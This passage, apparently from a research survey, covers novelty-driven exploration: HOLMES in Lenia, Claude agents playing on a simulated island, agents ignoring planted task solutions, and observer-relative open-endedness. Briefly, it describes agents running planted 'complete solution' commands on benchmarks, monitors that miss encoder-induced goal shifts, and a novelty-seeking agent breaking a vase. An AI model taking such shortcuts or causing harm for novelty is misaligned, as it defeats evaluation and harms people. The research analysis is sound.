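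Their alternative, HOLMES, starts with one small VAE and adds others during the search. When a VAE stops getting better at rebuilding its images, HOLMES freezes it and divides its patterns into two clusters according to their embeddings. Each cluster gets a new VAE, which can reuse what the frozen one learned but develops its own features. Each new pattern passes down this tree to a VAE at the end of a branch. After 11 splits, the tree had 23 VAEs, and the 12 at the ends of branches served as separate goal spaces. Together they still had less capacity than the single VAE.

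The VAEs in the tree learned very different features. Without guidance, the search chose one of the 12 goal spaces at random and then picked a target within it. Etcheverry and colleagues call the aim *meta-diversity*, which means finding different ways to describe patterns and then diverse patterns under each description.

They compared the searches on two kinds of pattern that researchers already studied. "Animals" are compact patterns that hold together, and the "non-animals" in this comparison spread across the grid like stripes or spirals. The single VAE led to a high diversity of animals but a low diversity of non-animals, possibly because VAEs tend to represent fine textures badly. HOLMES found more diversity than random search in both groups.

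In a run extended by another 10,000 trials, HOLMES also found patterns that emit other patterns, which Etcheverry and colleagues believe nobody had seen before in two-dimensional Lenia. The discovery shows that the method can find something new to specialists, but not that the hierarchy was necessary.

HOLMES trains all its VAEs to reconstruct images, so a difference that affects only a few pixels may be missing from every goal space in the tree. The VAEs also encode only the final image, so two patterns that look alike in it but move differently count as the same. Any variety in movement is therefore a side effect of the search for variety in appearance.

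### Steering with a few scores

Having several goal spaces lets a user redirect the search without retraining an encoder. After each split, Etcheverry and colleagues paused the search and had a simulated user score the VAEs at the ends of the branches. An automatic classifier determined each score by counting the animals, or the non-animals, among that VAE's patterns. The search then chose the higher-scoring goal spaces more often. The whole search used about 66 scores, an average of 6 at each of 11 pauses.

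This was enough to increase the diversity of whichever kind the simulated user preferred. An earlier version of the system gives figures for the mix of patterns. In Etcheverry, Oudeyer and Reinke (2020), in *Progressive Growing of Self-Organized Hierarchical Representations for Exploration*, the percentages were as follows, averaged over five repetitions:

| Search | Animals | Non-animals | Dead patterns |
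|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.4 | 62.2 | 22.4 |
| Guided toward animals | 26.5 | 45.9 | 27.7 |
| Guided toward non-animals | 4.9 | 79.6 | 15.5 |

Guidance raised the share of animals by about 70%, but non-animals remained the largest group. It also produced more dead patterns, perhaps because parameters that create compact shapes are often close to those that make everything die out.

The simulated user could count every pattern and always used the same criteria, whereas a person would look at a few examples for each VAE and might score them inconsistently. The classifier could also recognize only categories that researchers had already defined. Someone who wanted a kind of pattern that nobody has named would first have to notice it among the examples.

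The researchers used a human evaluator's judgements of diversity to help decide how to measure it. These judgements agreed best with the outline space for animals (98%) and with the original Lenia statistics for non-animals (92%), so the embedding that best matched the evaluator's judgements depended on the kind of pattern.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Language models can also invent goals without any explicit novelty score. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents on separate copies of a small simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inside an ordinary coding assistant. The agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, and nobody gave them a task.

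The agents perceived the island only as text that listed every object's name, position, size, orientation, shape and color. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared each agent's conversation but let it keep its notes.

The agents climbed the platforms, built towers, laid out mandalas and constellations, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One spelled its name in cubes. Another arranged 12 cubes as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand. Agents also ran experiments, and six agents discovered that an object thrown in the middle of a jump flies much higher, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

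The agents learned things from this activity that they could use later. The researchers gave the 13 experienced agents and 13 newcomers an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. Both groups used the same model, so the advantage came from the notes. But the groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower, and two experienced agents built shorter towers than any newcomer did.

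The experiment used no embedding-based novelty reward and did not train the model. Its instructions also described the agents as "naturally curious" and easily bored. The experiment is therefore only indirectly relevant to the argument about encoders. It shows that a capable model can set itself varied goals without a task, but not that changing an encoder would change those goals.

Describing the agents as curious may not have mattered much. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with shorter instructions that left this description out, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model mattered more. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full instructions and the same island, but took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The models differ in training as well as internal representations, and they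 ran in different coding assistants, so one can't attribute the difference to representation alone.

### What the agents counted as a repeat

The experiment contains some hints about how descriptions shape goals. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It would review its list of past shapes and choose one that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. For this agent, an arrangement was new if it had a new name. Moving the butterfly two meters to the left would have changed every coordinate in the observation but not the figure's name.

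The researchers also influenced what the agents would remember. They specified that the diary of past events should contain a one-sentence summary of each event and a short description without specific coordinates. At the start of each session, the agent automatically received only the summaries. Similar towers built in different places could therefore become nearly the same memory, much as an encoder merges similar observations. Names in the observations may also have had an effect. A platform called "Spire" seems more inviting than one called "Part 17", but nobody ran the island with neutral names to check.

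An incorrect note can also restrict an agent's goals. The agent that drew figures had recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing. It never stepped onto a raised platform in 30 hours, while the other 12 agents all recorded a technique for jumping onto platforms.

The scoring raises the same question about diversity as the Lenia searches. Cloos and colleagues counted distinct activities using a fixed list of labels, like "tower", "drawing" and "bowling". An anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat would all count as "drawing", so an agent that seemed to do something new every hour could be scored as repetitive. They note that the list limits how much variety their measure can detect.

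*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for curiosity that these agents haven't been shown to meet. It argues that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and keep what it learned. If it isn't given a subject to study, it must also choose one. The island agents clearly chose their own subjects and kept notes, and some tested explicit predictions. But their behavior alone doesn't show whether they chose their actions for what they expected to learn.

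Their account also rules out scores computed on a model's own output. This matters for goals because the input to φ determines what the model has to change. If φ takes the text of an answer, the model can earn novelty reward by writing something different, whereas if φ takes the environment's response, the model has to make something different happen.

### Encoded but not pursued

An agent can ignore something even when its observations include it. The agent that never climbed received the position and size of every platform in each observation, but it stayed on the ground because of its notes.

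*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language-model agents see useful information and fail to use it. The researchers placed complete task solutions where the agents were likely to find them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks such as managing emails, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the model used the command in only 0.53%.

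The gap was smaller in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

The information had reached the model as plain text, so no earlier step had removed it. The model's internal representation might still have given the text too little weight. But when the researchers let the same model reason for longer on Terminal-Bench, the share of discovered solutions it used rose from 18% to 46%. The model could evidently get the information from the text, but often didn't act on it. By contrast, giving agents an extra tool for editing files reduced the share of discovered solutions they used on a set of software repair tasks.

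These agents had assigned tasks, and some may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so the low percentages don't directly measure how much an agent without a task would overlook. For the same reason, a designer shouldn't infer a blind spot from behavior alone.

When an agent with a novelty reward doesn't open a drawer, one can first check whether opening it changes the embedding and earns a high score. If it does, the problem is more likely to be in the learning algorithm or the competing rewards, and a new encoder might make no difference.

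### New goals under the same objective

Changing an agent's encoder can give it new goals even if its stated objective stays the same. Suppose the objective is to maximize novelty as measured on φ. With the position-only encoder, the agent walks around the room. If someone replaces that encoder with one that also represents the screen, the reward formula is the same, but the agent soon has a reason to stop walking and watch the screen's patterns. An encoder that trains during exploration can cause the same shift gradually.

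If an agent has a goal space, updating the embedding can directly change what a stored target means. In the corridor example, an update changed the embedding from the cell number to the cell number minus 3, so a target of 5 used to mean cell 5 and now means cell 8. The agent may pursue the same number and end up in a different cell. HOLMES limits this by freezing each VAE when it splits, but the VAEs at the ends of the branches continue to train.

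This differs from what researchers usually call *goal drift*. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term for cases in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the task's overall goal. In one example, an agent identifies the actress it needs for its answer in its first search, but then runs three more searches on the same film. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to detect such departures and direct the agent back to its task.

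That kind of monitoring compares an agent's behavior with its assigned goal, but the agent in the room has no assigned goal. It was maximizing novelty both before and after the encoder changed, so a monitor that checks behavior against the stated objective would detect nothing wrong.

A better check is to keep a fixed set of observations and score them with the old and new encoders against the same past experience. If opening the drawer used to rank above a new screen pattern and now ranks below it, the agent's behavior will probably change. This check can reveal a likely change before the new encoder goes into use, but only for situations in the set.

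The two problems can also occur together. If an agent has a task and a novelty bonus, a new encoder may make some distraction more rewarding than the task. The agent then departs from its assigned goal because of a change that nobody intended to affect its goals.

### Whose distinctions should count?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty relative to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, which could be images, designs or behaviors, and learns to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T for which

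$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, something harder to predict always comes later. The series is learnable if seeing more of it makes later items easier to predict, so that for t < t′ < T,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Under one definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. A screen of uniform random noise doesn't stay novel, because the observer eventually learns the distribution and the output never becomes less predictable after that. A television that keeps switching arbitrarily to unrelated channels can stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

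The same output can be both novel and learnable for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student could find them both novel and learnable.

In this definition, the error measure determines what is interesting, because it specifies which features the observer tries to predict. The encoder does much the same for an agent with a novelty reward. Such an agent is in effect its own observer, and much of what it finds new, such as the first drawer it opens, will be familiar to people. The high throw on the island was also new to the island's builders, which makes it a more useful discovery for them.

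Hughes and colleagues treat the choice of observer as a free parameter, but argue that human observers should take priority when people build AI systems. People want discoveries that are valuable to them, and they can't properly oversee a system whose products they no longer understand. The researchers also acknowledge that no one yet knows how to direct an open-ended system without making it less open-ended.

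Giving priority to people still doesn't determine which distinctions to use. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems: A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that no single true "interesting" diversity exists, so the search should learn several descriptions and let a user's feedback favor some of them later. This seems the best available approach when nobody knows in advance what they are looking for. It also requires little effort from users, if real users can steer a search with roughly 66 scores. But they can choose only among distinctions that at least one of the encoders makes.

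An agent that acts around people needs an encoder that captures certain distinctions before it starts exploring. For instance, the encoder should represent an intact vase differently from a broken one, even if the difference doesn't help the agent predict its own actions. But an agent rewarded for novelty may break the vase to see something new, so something other than novelty has to prevent this.
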